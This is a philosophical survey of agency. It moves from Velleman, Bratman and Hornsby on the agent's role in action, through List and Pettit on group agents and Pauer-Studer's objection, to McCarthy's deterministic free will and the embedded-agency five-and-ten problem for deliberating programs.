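Velleman begins with what we ordinarily take an agent to do. For example, Nadia wants a quiet weekend and also wants to help her friend. She considers what each desire gives her reason to do, sides with one of them, forms an intention and carries it out. Her siding with a desire affects whether it prevails. Velleman therefore needs a mental state that comes between a person's motives and her behaviour and affects which motives prevail.

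Frankfurt first suggested that a person takes part in her action when she has a higher-order desire for the motive behind it to move her. An unwilling addict has no such desire about his craving. Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire is only another desire, and someone can feel as detached from it as from a craving. He appealed instead to the person's values. Velleman thinks people can be alienated from their values as well. For example, a man who has given up a strict religion may still feel its disapproval of dancing and wish he didn't.

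According to Velleman, these proposals all fail because each picks out something that a person can examine and reject, and she is the one who rejects it. Whatever plays her part must therefore be at work in every such review, even when it is itself under review. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose Nadia asks whether to go along with this desire. She is then looking for reasons for and against doing so, which means the desire is already at work. If she managed to suspend it, she would stop deliberating.

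This desire can also affect which motive a person acts on. If Nadia concludes that she has better reasons to help, the desire adds its force to her wish to help, and together they may outweigh a stronger wish to rest. We would ordinarily say that she sided with her wish to help. In the addict, the craving outweighs the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which explains why he seems to be a bystander. Velleman calls this desire "functionally identical to the agent".

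Velleman considers this a reduction of the agent's role to that of a mental state, not a denial that there are agents. A person digests her dinner by having a digestive system that digests it, without doing anything in addition to what the system does. Similarly, Velleman thinks, she initiates actions by having a system in her that initiates them. Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, points out that Velleman claims only that mental states *could* play the agent's part in this way. Velleman is trying to show that agency is compatible with a scientific picture of causes, and a model of how agency might work is enough to show that.

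The 1992 proposal has a weakness, however. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle whether Nadia rests or helps, but people can lack that desire and still be agents, as the man who goes on reading his mystery novel perhaps does. A desire to act for *some* reason or other is harder to lose, but it can't settle what she does, because she has some reason to do either.

### From acting on reasons to making sense

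Velleman later changed his description of the motive. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), he compares two catches. In the first, a child knocks a glass off a table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realise it is falling. In the second, an older child holds up the glass and calls "Here, catch!", and you catch it. The movement has the same goal both times, so having a goal can't be what makes the second catch a full-blooded action. Velleman thinks the difference is that you consciously control the second catch.

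If taking control of one's behaviour were itself a full-blooded action, a person would have to take control of that too, and so on without end. Velleman therefore treats it as something she does only in the thin sense in which she catches a glass by reflex. He compares full-blooded action to work under management, where neither the work nor the managing is itself a managed enterprise. The aim of being in control can't be one of the person's ends either, since she would already have to be an agent to have ends, so Velleman calls it "subagential". He thinks belief similarly aims at the truth even in people who don't care whether their beliefs are true, because the aim can belong to the mechanisms that form and revise those beliefs.

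In the second catch, the aim of conscious control works as follows:

1. You want to save the glass and see that you could do it by putting out your hand.
2. Your inclination to be in conscious control holds you back until you have accepted that you are going to do something in particular.
3. You accept that you will put out your hand.
4. Doing what you have accepted you will do keeps you in control, so the inclination that was holding you back now adds its force to your desire to save the glass.
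5. You put out your hand because you accepted that you would.

This is the self-fulfilling belief that Joyce uses in his account of deliberation. In the reflex catch, you learn what you are doing by seeing yourself do it.

By the time of *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman was describing the aim as making sense to oneself. In a symposium on the book, Clark, Schapiro and colleagues' *Special Issue VII* (2014), he gives the example of someone who is sobbing uncontrollably, then gets a hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. Grief is her motive throughout, but crying now makes sense to her as a response to what has happened, and this is partly why she continues. If she had been unable to think of anything to cry about, her tears would have tapered off. Her drive to understand herself therefore affects how she acts on her other motives. Velleman compares it to wanting to be efficient,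 since a person can be efficient only while pursuing something else. On this view, reasons for acting are considerations that indicate what it would make sense to do.

This helps with the weakness in the 1992 proposal. One option can make more sense than another, so the same aim can be present in every action and still favour helping over resting.

Phil Clark questions whether the aim is the same each time, comparing acting with searching. Someone looking for her keys must want to find her keys, but she needn't have a general desire to find things. Perhaps someone who acts similarly aims only to make sense of that particular action, in which case no single motive is common to all agents. Velleman replies that before Nadia has decided whether to help, she can't have an aim that concerns only helping. To play a part in her choice, the aim must be to do whichever option makes more sense. This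 seems right about choices, though people also do many things without considering an alternative.

### Plans that speak for a person

Michael Bratman gives the agent's part to plans. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes this view in detail before criticising it. A plan is a stable intention. Once someone adopts a plan, she needs a special reason to reconsider it, and unless she reconsiders, she can be expected to carry it out. A policy is an open-ended plan for a certain kind of situation, and some policies are about which considerations to count in deliberation and how much. For example, a hiring committee might decide to give great weight to an applicant's field and none to their rank. Nadia might have a policy that once she has promised something, wanting a rest doesn't count against doing it.

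On Bratman's view, such a policy settles which of Nadia's desires count as what she herself wants. The policy must actually affect how she deliberates and must not conflict with her other policies of this kind. It must also support its own influence, much as a department might agree by consensus to decide things by consensus. This self-support is meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because Nadia needs no further attitude to endorse the policy.

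A policy can represent where Nadia stands because it helps make her the same person over time. Like John Locke, Bratman thinks that being the same person is largely a matter of psychological continuity, but he adds intentions to the memories that Locke emphasised. If Nadia helps on Saturday because she decided to on Tuesday, and she decided to because of a policy she adopted years ago, the policy connects her past with what she is doing now. The resentment that Velleman voiced at the meeting played no such role in his life.

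Bratman's claims are more modest than Velleman's. Velleman looks for a motive that an agent *can't* disown, whereas Bratman requires only a policy that she *doesn't* disown, and he allows that other structures might play the same role. Millgram says that Velleman's candidate strikes everyone who encounters it as "wacko", but Bratman's proposal uses states that people obviously have.

Millgram raises two objections to Bratman's proposal. Plans are useful partly because reasons often don't settle what to do. Someone driving to San Francisco may have no reason to prefer one motorway to another, and just has to pick. If people adopt policies about what matters in the same way, they may see those policies as professors see a rule adopted at a department meeting, which they apply without thinking that it states their real reasons. Millgram also argues that someone whose policies were all wrong,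 even the most basic ones, couldn't properly face up to this by deciding to live differently, since the decision would have to come from the policies she was rejecting. Velleman's aim does better here, because Nadia could give up every policy she has and still want to make sense to herself.

### Does the agent disappear?

Hornsby thinks it is already a mistake to look for a mental state to play the agent's part. An action is a person's doing something, so finding an action means finding an agent. In *Agency and Alienation*, she imagines Jane, who receives a very detailed account of the electrical and chemical events that occur when someone moves his arm, with no mention of any organism in which they occur. Jane understands how the arm comes to move, but she can't find anybody moving it. Hornsby argues that adding another state to such an account can't help, and that a state playing the agent's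 role "brings too little too late". It is too little because agents are whole human beings, and too late because they were already involved in everything that led up to the action.

Hornsby also doubts that the standard story is adequate even for addicts. The addict's craving is his own, although he disapproves of it. His case differs from anarchic hand syndrome, in which someone's hand moves against her will and nothing in her psychology explains why. The addict fails to exercise a capacity for self-control that only a human agent could have. By contrast, a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper has no defect in her agency, though she isn't deliberating much or expressing any deep values. Her ordinary beliefs and desires are enough to explain what she does.

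The example of the woman with the newspaper counts against the 1992 proposal more than against Velleman's later view, on which the aim of making sense also operates in routine actions. Velleman says that it mostly does so unconsciously. As evidence he cites social psychology experiments in which people came to believe things that researchers had induced them to say, or to want things that researchers had induced them to choose. These results show that people like their attitudes to fit their behaviour, but they do not show that this preference is what makes people agents.

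Hornsby's main argument is less convincing. Jane's account doesn't mention a person, but it may still describe what happens when a person moves his arm. Clarke argues that an agent's causing something could consist in events causing other events, even if nobody can define the one in terms of the other. When water dissolves sugar, we don't object that an explanation mentioning only molecular events leaves out the water, so anyone who thinks that agents are different has to say why.

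Hornsby proposes instead that someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, thereby exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and her arm rises because she tries. This gives the right result when the neuroscientist intervenes, because he pre-empts the man's capacity. She accepts that the account is circular, since she isn't offering a reduction. But someone could still ask what having the capacity consists in, and the answer might be in terms of states and events.

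### Who settles what happens?

Pereboom directs a more specific argument about disappearing agents at philosophers who think that free choices are undetermined but ultimately caused only by events and states. Suppose Nadia's moral motives favour helping, her self-interest favours staying at home, and the two are equally strong. Everything that happens beforehand makes it only about 50% probable that she will decide to help. Pereboom argues that nothing then settles whether she decides to help, so she doesn't settle it either, and she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires. He thinks she could have this control only if she were a fundamental cause herself, over and above the events involving her.

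Clarke answers that if Nadia decides to help, her deciding settles the matter, and since she is the one who decides, she settles it. Pereboom can't easily deny this, because his argument grants that people make decisions even if they aren't fundamental causes. He could define "settling" so that only a fundamental cause can do it, but his opponents would then deny that free choice requires settling in that sense.

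A problem of luck remains. In a possible world exactly like ours until the moment of decision, Nadia decides to stay at home instead, and nothing earlier explains the difference. Clarke takes this problem seriously but points out that it also arises if Nadia is a fundamental cause, since she would exercise her special power differently in the two worlds. Making her a fundamental cause therefore doesn't solve the problem without further argument.

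In *Agency*, Robert H. Wallace thinks reductionists still have to explain the agent's part in action in a way that fits common sense. If mental states do all the causal work, it seems that an agent such as Nadia can contribute only by being identical with those states or by adding something to them. But she isn't a set of mental states, and a reductionist can't say that she adds anything. Wallace escapes the dilemma by comparing her agency to a ballet, which isn't identical with several dancers moving in certain ways but isn't separate from them either. He thinks Velleman was wrong to look for one part of the mind to stand in for the agent, because agency depends on how the causes of an action are connected with the rest of the person's mind.

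This gives Wallace a single explanation of deviant causation and alienation. The climber's fear loosens his grip regardless of nearly everything else he thinks or cares about. Wallace also describes a man with a compulsion to check that a gas stove is off. He checks because he cares about his family's safety, and he sometimes even approves of checking, but he will check whether or not he approves. In both cases, the person's other attitudes can't make a difference. Nadia's panicked "yes" seems similar. The woman buying a newspaper is different, since she would presumably have walked past the shop if she had remembered she needed the money for bus fare.

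Wallace offers this only as a sketch, and it needs at least one addition. A bad mood can connect with nearly everything in someone's mind and influence all her behaviour without making any of it more fully her own. Whether an action is fully her own seems to depend on whether it is sensitive to what she takes to be reasons. Velleman may therefore have been right that a concern with reasons is part of what makes someone an agent, even if no single motive plays the agent's part.

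### One more motive to step back from

A Kantian can object that Velleman has merely supplied another desire for Korsgaard's reflective agent to step back from. Velleman replies that she can't step back from this desire without using it, since asking whether it gives her a reason already exercises the concern for reasons. This reply works well for the desire he proposed in 1992, but less well for the aim of making sense to oneself.

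Given Nadia's record, backing out again would be easy to understand, but she can still ask whether that is any reason to do it. Velleman could reply that what makes sense for her also depends on what she cares about and how she sees herself. He thinks people can become brave partly by thinking of themselves as brave, and in the same way, Nadia might become someone who turns up. But even if helping would make perfect sense given everything about her, she could still wonder whether she *ought* to help.

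Hussain grants that a motive might play the agent's part, but asks what plays the part of her awareness that a consideration justifies an action. On Velleman's model, she is aware that the consideration would help to explain the action. Helping to explain the action may be what makes the consideration a reason, but it doesn't seem to be the same thing as being a reason. Silverstein, following Velleman, held that people can respond to a reason's justifying force without recognising it as such. Hussain doubts that this kind of reply helps, because someone who sees only that a consideration explains her action doesn't yet see it as justifying anything.

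Tamar Schapiro isn't sure what "making sense" means in Velleman's account. She imagines sitting down to mark papers and finding after an hour that she has only browsed the web and shopped online. She might say "I don't know what I've been doing!", and Velleman replies that this is exactly the failure he has in mind. But Schapiro points out that she might have predicted her own weakness. She could then explain the wasted hour, even though what she was doing didn't agree with what she had decided to do. Velleman's account seems to need agents both to be able to explain themselves and to be at one with themselves, which are different achievements.

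### What the account has to explain

How serious these objections are depends on whether Velleman's account must reproduce the deliberator's question or only explain why she asks it and why her answer moves her to act.

The first requirement is reasonable if it means that the account must describe Nadia as asking the question she thinks she is asking. She wants to know whether her friend's need is a good reason to help. An account that implies she is really asking which option would be easiest to explain fails this requirement. But it is unreasonable to require that the account put its reader in Nadia's position. No description of Nadia can make up her mind for her, just as no description of digestion can digest food.

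One test is whether Nadia could believe the account and go on deliberating. Suppose she learns that she cares about reasons because she has a drive to make sense to herself. She could accept this and keep deliberating, just as a mathematician can learn that curiosity drives her work and keep checking a proof. But if Nadia is told that her friend's need is a reason *because* helping would make sense to her, she may well object that it is a reason because her friend has no one else with a van.

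Velleman's account is therefore more plausible as an explanation of why reasons move people than as an account of what reasons are. A functionalist about agency could accept that explanation and leave the nature of reasons to moral philosophers, but would still have to explain, in answer to Hussain, what makes Nadia's thought a thought about reasons.

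## Does turning beliefs and desires into behaviour make a system an agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit introduce their account of agency with a small robot that rolls around a tabletop and sets upright any cylinder it finds lying on its side. They state the belief-desire model generally enough to cover machines. On their account, an agent needs representational states, which register how things are, motivational states, which specify how things are to be, and a capacity to process these states so as to act on them. The robot's cameras and memory register where the cylinders are, its goal is to have them all upright, and its program turns this information and the goal into movements. List and Pettit hold that these conditions are necessary and together sufficient for agency, so on their account the robot is an agent even though it has no thoughts about reasons.

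Champagne (2014), reviewing the book, complains that its definitions don't help much, because they say only that a representational state plays the role of depicting the world and a motivational state plays the role of motivating action. But the robot example shows more about what the first role involves. If engineers fed its cameras a false picture of a fallen cylinder, the robot would move towards the spot and reach for a cylinder that wasn't there. Its movements depend directly on the state that registers the table, and only indirectly on the table itself.

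List and Pettit also require "a modicum of rationality". An agent's representations must match the facts reasonably well, its attitudes must fit together, and its actions must fit its attitudes. The robot can make occasional mistakes, but if its internal record had nothing to do with the cylinders, it would not be an agent.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit want the account to cover firms, courts and states. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economists use the same models to explain the behaviour of firms as they use for individuals, and that theorists of international relations do the same for states. He thinks that if our best explanations require treating a firm as an agent, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one.

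A group's beliefs have to depend somehow on its members' beliefs, and the obvious method is majority voting. List and Pettit show that this can go wrong with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if he had an obligation not to do a certain thing and he did it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Was he obliged not to do it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
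|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges can each be consistent while their court holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the defendant had the obligation, that he broke it, and that he isn't liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first pointed out this paradox in courts. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and it can arise whenever a group votes on connected questions. For example, most members of a panel of climate experts could agree that emissions are above some threshold, and most could agree that emissions above it will raise temperatures by a certain amount, yet most could deny that temperatures will rise that much.

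Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit cite a theorem that no method of combining individual opinions can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual opinions.
- It always produces consistent and complete group opinions.
- It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
- It settles each question by the members' opinions on that question alone, and in the same way for every question.

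They think groups should usually give up the last condition. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the obligation and the action, and the court derives its verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. If liability also depended on a third premise, and each judge rejected a different premise, all three premises would pass by two votes to one, and the court would find the defendant liable although every judge thought he wasn't.

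Champagne doubts that List and Pettit can hold both that members' contributions fix a group's attitudes and that talk of the group is indispensable. The court example shows how members' contributions can fix a group's attitudes. Suppose Judge 2 changes his mind on both premises, and now thinks that the defendant did the thing but had no obligation not to. No judge's opinion about liability has changed, but the majority now rejects the premise that the defendant had an obligation, so the court finds him not liable. The verdict is fixed by the judges' votes on the premises rather than by their opinions about liability. It is less clear that talk of the court's beliefs is indispensable, since someone who knew all the votes and the procedure could predict the verdict without it, though the procedure is itself a fact about how the group works.

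### Rationality and reasoning

A court that uses the premise-based procedure behaves like a person who reasons. It draws the conclusion that its other beliefs support, and it can cite those beliefs if the defendant asks why he is liable. A court that voted only on the conclusion would also be consistent, but it would have no collective view about why he isn't liable. List and Pettit say that a group using the premise-based procedure "collectivizes" reason.

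But a clerk or a spreadsheet could work out the verdict from a list of votes. The procedure keeps the court consistent without anybody noticing that it was about to contradict itself. Pettit distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A system is rational to the extent that its attitudes fit the facts, one another and its actions. To reason, it must also form beliefs about how propositions bear on one another, and use those beliefs to control what it thinks. The tabletop robot is rational to some degree but doesn't reason. Champagne mentions a group that comes closer to reasoning, in which the members learn that their votes were inconsistent and vote again.

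### Pauer-Studer's objection

In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer argues that List and Pettit can't add reasoning to the account they began with. The court in the example has to choose between a premise-based and a conclusion-based procedure, and its choice settles whether the defendant is liable. Both procedures avoid the contradiction, so the court can't choose between them by asking which one works. It must ask which one it has reason to use. It can do this only if it can already respond to reasons, so it can't get this ability from the procedure. Pauer-Studer concludes that responsiveness to reasons must be a condition of agency from the start. But responsiveness to reasons is a normative feature, and she thinks normative features have no purely functional description. She therefore rejects the functional account as an account of agency, rather than asking for a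 fourth condition.

The robot doesn't choose its program. Pauer-Studer accepts that the program explains how the robot moves, but says that the robot "is not an agent in the full sense" and has beliefs and desires only metaphorically.

To show what the robot lacks, Pauer-Studer mainly uses the example of a hungry man who believes he can get food at the café round the corner, and walks there. His hunger and his belief cause him to go. But he can also ask whether he *should* go, and his hunger is then a reason for going as well as a cause. He might weigh it against the thought that he would eat more healthily at home. Pauer-Studer wants to keep the causal explanation and connect it with the man's reasons. She thinks he has to make the connection himself, by forming an intention that then moves him. Otherwise his walking to the café would be independent of his thinking about whether to go.

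A defender of the belief-desire model might say that it already includes a norm, because a person who wants an end should take the necessary means or give it up. Pauer-Studer replies that the man could comply with this norm without asking whether he has reason to do either. He might go to the café or stop wanting to eat without ever considering whether the food was worth the walk.

The objection is weakest in its claim about choosing a procedure. If the court could act only on a procedure it had chosen for a reason, it would need another procedure for making that choice, and a reason for using that one. The same would be true of people, but nobody chose how they first drew conclusions. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about Pettit's view that people form a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. It is hard to see how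 the group could take this step unless it were already an agent.

Founders, legislators or the judges themselves can choose the court's procedure, and they are already agents. Pauer-Studer herself says that group agents come into existence when people found them. She is still right that people can question how they make decisions, and that a court that could never do so would lack something important. But the court could gain this ability later if a rule allowed the judges to review their own procedure.

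### Does "normative" mean "not functional"?

The rest of the objection depends on inferring that what is normative is not functional. Norms concern what someone ought to do, and describing a state's causal role only tells us what the state does. No description of what the hungry man does will establish, by itself, that he ought to go to the café.

But a norm is different from a person's responsiveness to it. Seven times eight is 56 whatever a pupil is disposed to write. Whether a pupil can multiply is a fact about him, and his teacher can establish it by seeing how he answers and what he does when she points out a mistake. Similarly, we can ask whether the hungry man would have stayed at home if he had learned that the café's food was bad. This answers the simplest version of Pauer-Studer's argument. Norms remain part of the description, however, because the teacher has to know the right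 answers before she can tell that the pupil is responding to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism traces a deeper version of the argument to Davidson, Dennett and John McDowell. They hold that we ascribe beliefs and desires to a person to make sense of her behaviour, by showing that it roughly conforms to standards for how people ought to think and act. An empirical theory of what causes what is held to different standards and relies on a different kind of evidence. They therefore see no reason to expect the rational relations that define beliefs and desires to correspond to causal relations among a person's inner states.

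Some functionalists reply that the supposed norms are idealised descriptions. Boyle's law describes how the pressure and volume of a gas are related under ideal conditions, and a theory of the mind could do the same for what people would do. Others agree that norms guide us when we ascribe beliefs, but think we can confirm these ascriptions as long as the causes in people's heads roughly match the norms. Still others say we look for people who think as we do, including when we think badly, as when a gambler expects red because black has come up five times.

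These replies make it plausible that states with causal roles can be beliefs and desires, but the comparison with Boyle's law doesn't explain error. A gas that departs from the law hasn't made a mistake. If the hungry man decides to go to the café, knows he has to stand up to get there, and stays in his chair without changing his mind, he has gone wrong by his own standards.

One way to explain error is to define functions by their history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defends such a definition, partly because other definitions deal badly with things that can't perform their functions. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts did so and this helped hearts to persist. Pauer-Studer says that if the robot's program fails, there is no robot, but it similarly seems more natural to say that there is a broken one.

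This reply creates a problem for functionalists who define a state by its present causes and effects. Two robots could have identical circuits and both knock cylinders over, even though engineers built one to knock them over and the other to stand them up. Only the second would be malfunctioning, although their inner states have the same effects.

A malfunction also differs from a failure to do what there is reason to do. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping its host's gut, so a tapeworm with blunt hooks is defective, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to sharpen them. Proper functions explain how a state can fail by some standard, but not why anyone should care about that standard.

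Some philosophers make norms part of a state's functional role, so an account of agency can be both normative and functional. *Normative Functionalism in the Pittsburgh School* (2012) finds this approach in Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and McDowell, who explain the ability to make judgements, and so to act as an agent, largely by responsiveness to norms. On this view, List and Pettit's robot might not qualify as an agent, because although its states have causes and effects, it isn't obvious that they answer to norms in the required way.

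### Beliefs about what supports what

Pettit's account of reasoning offers a reply that stays closer to causal roles. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, may simply come to believe that the match is off. But she may also believe that the first two propositions support the third. On Pettit's account in *Lecture 2. Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*, such beliefs help people who disagree find out whether they differ about a premise or about what follows from it, and they can test a supposed link on other cases. A belief about support could therefore have its own causal role, leading a person to a conclusion and leading her to reconsider if somebody found a counterexample.

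Broome (2016), in *Responses*, agrees that someone who reasons from some beliefs to a new one has a belief linking them, but denies that this linking belief makes her thinking count as reasoning. If it were just another premise, she would need another belief to link it to the rest, and so on without end. He also finds it unclear how a belief could control a process or make that process something she does.

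Pettit's proposal faces a further problem when reasoning ends in an intention. Broome imagines someone who intends to raise money for famine relief and believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it. Suppose she also believes that if she raises the money, and running is the best way to raise it, then she will run. This belief could just as easily lead her to predict that she will run as to form an intention to run. She could instead believe that rationality requires her to intend to run, but Broome points out that children take means to their ends before they have concepts like rationality and intention. So Pettit's proposal suits the court's verdict, which is a belief about liability, better than it suits the hungry man's decision.

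Broome thinks that a person who reasons is following a rule, and he explains rule-following by her dispositions. Someone adding up a long column of numbers is disposed to reach a certain answer and for it to seem right to her. That is, she thinks there is a right answer and that she has it, but recognises that checking might show she was wrong. By her own rule, the right answer is the one she would reach most often if she repeated the sum. She can therefore make a mistake by her own standard, unlike someone who picks a number at random, since checking a random pick would make no sense.

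If Broome is right, we can describe how a norm guides a person in terms of her dispositions, which Pauer-Studer says is impossible. But the standard his account provides may be a bad one. Broome uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 to 1,000 and gets 1,004. If the pupil keeps getting this answer, he is following his own rule correctly, though it isn't the rule of addition. Broome treats what makes reasoning correct as a separate question. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) explains how creatures like us might come to follow rules through joint action, teaching and learning. The pupil's teacher is part of this explanation and can tell him that he has gone wrong, but a whole community might also follow a bad rule.

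The hungry man might be consistently disposed to treat any hunger as a sufficient reason to eat out. He would then be right, by his own rule, to go to the café every time he felt hungry. When he asks whether he should go, he may be asking whether to keep the rule. A functional account can describe him asking this and how his answer changes what he does. It doesn't establish which answer is correct, but an account of what agents are doesn't have to.

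It does have to explain what makes his question a question about reasons. Broome's account relies on an answer seeming right, which already involves thinking that there is a right answer. The beliefs about support in Pettit's account explain how someone can judge that one proposition follows from others, but hunger counts in favour of going to a café without entailing it, and other considerations can outweigh hunger. Hussain's question about Velleman therefore applies here too. Pauer-Studer has identified something that functionalists haven't fully explained, but her argument doesn't show that they can't.

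### Does her own account do better?

Pauer-Studer's positive account starts from Velleman's idea that agents aim to make sense to themselves. She adds that what makes sense to an agent depends on its normative identity, the values, norms and projects it endorses. A group's constitution gives it such an identity by defining its legal form and its aims.

This account helps a group choose a procedure. A court has to justify its verdicts to the people they affect, so it makes sense for it to vote on the premises. Friends choosing a restaurant can just vote on restaurants. The theorem about voting shows that a group has to give something up, and this account helps explain why different groups should give up different things.

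Her account may not survive her own objection. In her summary of Velleman, the drive towards self-understanding is a mental state that connects the power of reasons to justify with their power to motivate. If the drive does this through its causes and effects, she has accepted the kind of explanation she says can't be given. She also says that an agent has to endorse its attitudes, and she might insist that no causal account captures endorsement. But then she has named the connection between causes and reasons without explaining it.

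Groups make the problem easier to see. Suppose a company appoints an officer to check every proposal against the company's constitution and block any that don't fit. Engineers could give the tabletop robot a list of purposes and a routine that checks its options against the list in the same way. Pauer-Studer would have to explain why the company's check contributes to self-understanding and the robot's doesn't.

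An action can also fit an agent's identity without being justified. Pauer-Studer says a company that claims to respect workers' rights acts incoherently if it moves production to countries where workers have little protection and exploits this. But she grants that the move would make sense for a company committed to ruthless profit. She thinks public scrutiny pushes companies towards ethical codes, which give them a standard to meet. That may be true of many companies, but a ruthless one with no such code could be intelligible to itself and still have strong reasons to behave differently.

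What went wrong in some of Pauer-Studer's cases seems explainable without appeal to self-understanding. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch in 1989, and the two then competed fiercely. Pauer-Studer says this made no sense given the firm's aim of economic success. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that accounts of AI agency that appeal to real inner representations should also require some unity of purpose. The same requirement would explain what was wrong at Arthur Andersen, and a functionalist could add it to List and Pettit's conditions.

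List's later paper keeps the original conditions, but only as conditions for being an *intentional* agent. A *moral* agent must also be able to judge what is right or permissible and respond appropriately to those judgements. Pauer-Studer would probably object that this still leaves the functional and normative sides unconnected, but the distinction describes the cases reasonably well. The man on his way to the café can ask whether he should turn back, whereas the robot, like the cat stalking a bird, is only an intentional agent. If a child has laid a cylinder on its side as part of a game, the robot will set it upright, because nothing in its program lets the game count as a reason to leave the cylinder alone.

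## Can a program be built to deliberate from its own point of view?

List and Pettit's tabletop robot never compares one course of action with another. A robot that carries parcels around a hospital might have to. Suppose its battery is low and a ward is waiting for the parcel it is carrying. It can recharge first and deliver late, or deliver now and return to the charger with almost no power left. Its program could choose as follows:

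1. List the actions open to the robot, here recharging and delivering.
2. Copy the robot's model of the hospital once for each action, and work out in that copy what would happen if the robot performed it.
3. Score each result. A full battery and a late parcel score 10, and a prompt delivery with a nearly flat battery scores 12.
4. Perform the action with the highest score.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, treat a loop like this as necessary for the kind of agency people show when they deliberate. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus. She thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and she values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, or −3 on average, and she should take the bus if that is worth more. Adlam et al. emphasise the copying, because a deliberator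 has to work through several possibilities from the same information. Physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state, so they argue that a purely quantum system couldn't deliberate. This obstacle doesn't apply to an ordinary computer, which can copy its data.

The loop describes deliberation entirely in terms of cause and effect. Whether it also gives the robot something like a standpoint depends on how the robot's model represents the robot's own choice.

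### Two options in a deterministic machine

Every step of the loop can be deterministic, even though the program considers two options and the robot will take only one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the most basic kind of free will required nothing more. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides the mechanism into two parts. The first uses a function, Result(*a*, *s*), which gives the situation that would follow if the robot performed action *a* in situation *s*. This part is non-deterministic because it gives one result for recharging and another for delivering, without specifying which the robot will do. The second part compares the results and performs the action whose result is preferred. Together the two parts determine what the robot does, but the second can't operate unless the first has supplied a result for each option.

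McCarthy's test concerns how a system works inside, so one system can pass and another fail even if they behave identically. One program for noughts and crosses might compare the consequences of its moves, while another looks up each position in a table and makes the move listed there. Only the first has free will in his sense, even if both always make the same moves. He thought that a frog catching a fly probably just reacts to it, and that people often do the same once they have practised something.

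An observer can sometimes tell from behavior whether an agent is working out the results of its actions or looking up responses in a table. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to send a prize bouncing off six baffles, ending up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, giving 64 arrangements. If the ape learned from 32 of them and then succeeded with the rest without further trial and error, it would probably be working out where the prize would go. In complicated environments, a table isn't practical. Adlam and her co-authors point out that even for the choice between walking and taking the bus, it would need an entry for every combination of weather, timetable and goals.

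The loop also needs a list of actions the robot *can* perform. McCarthy (2000) suggested imagining that we cut the wires that carry the controller's commands and send our own signals along them instead. The robot can do whatever some sequence of these signals would bring about, so it can recharge even if its program guarantees that it won't. This resembles Bok's view that our alternatives are whatever we would do if we chose to. McCarthy thought this notion of "can" was the right one for a program to use because a program has not computed what it will do until it finishes reasoning.

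What counts as possible for a person depends on where we cut between him and the rest of the world. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals enter his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned to. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that only sends decisions to the rest of his brain, he can't dial the President's private number unless he knows it. McCarthy thought each of these notions of possibility was useful for some purpose. But the engineer decides where to cut, and so which part of the world counts as the robot.

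### Why the robot can't take its choice as given

Suppose the engineers give the robot a complete description of itself, including its program, and it works out that it is going to deliver the parcel. Recharging now has a probability of zero. If the robot estimates the results of an action by conditional probability, it has to calculate

P(result | recharge) = P(result and recharge) / P(recharge) = 0/0

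which is undefined. It can no longer score recharging, so it has nothing to compare delivering with. Even the weak version of Spohn and Levi's thesis rules out this situation.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this is a general problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, without including themselves in it. But the robot is in the hospital, so its own choice is one of the facts about the hospital.

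A program that uses logical proof instead of probability can go wrong even when it has all the facts. In the five-and-ten problem, a program may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets the one it takes. It first spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

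1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if you can prove that a proof of S would make S true, you can prove S.
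6. So the program proves S and takes the $5.

S is true, so the program has made no logical error. Its mistake is to use the logician's "if" to decide what *would* happen if it took the $10. Similarly, the hospital robot might prove that if it delivers the parcel, the score will be zero, which is true only because it won't deliver. Further thought wouldn't help it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program favours the $5 by design, because it takes the $10 only by default. A program that accepted the shortest proof about both bills would take the $10 here, but it could still go wrong in a world that was harder to predict.

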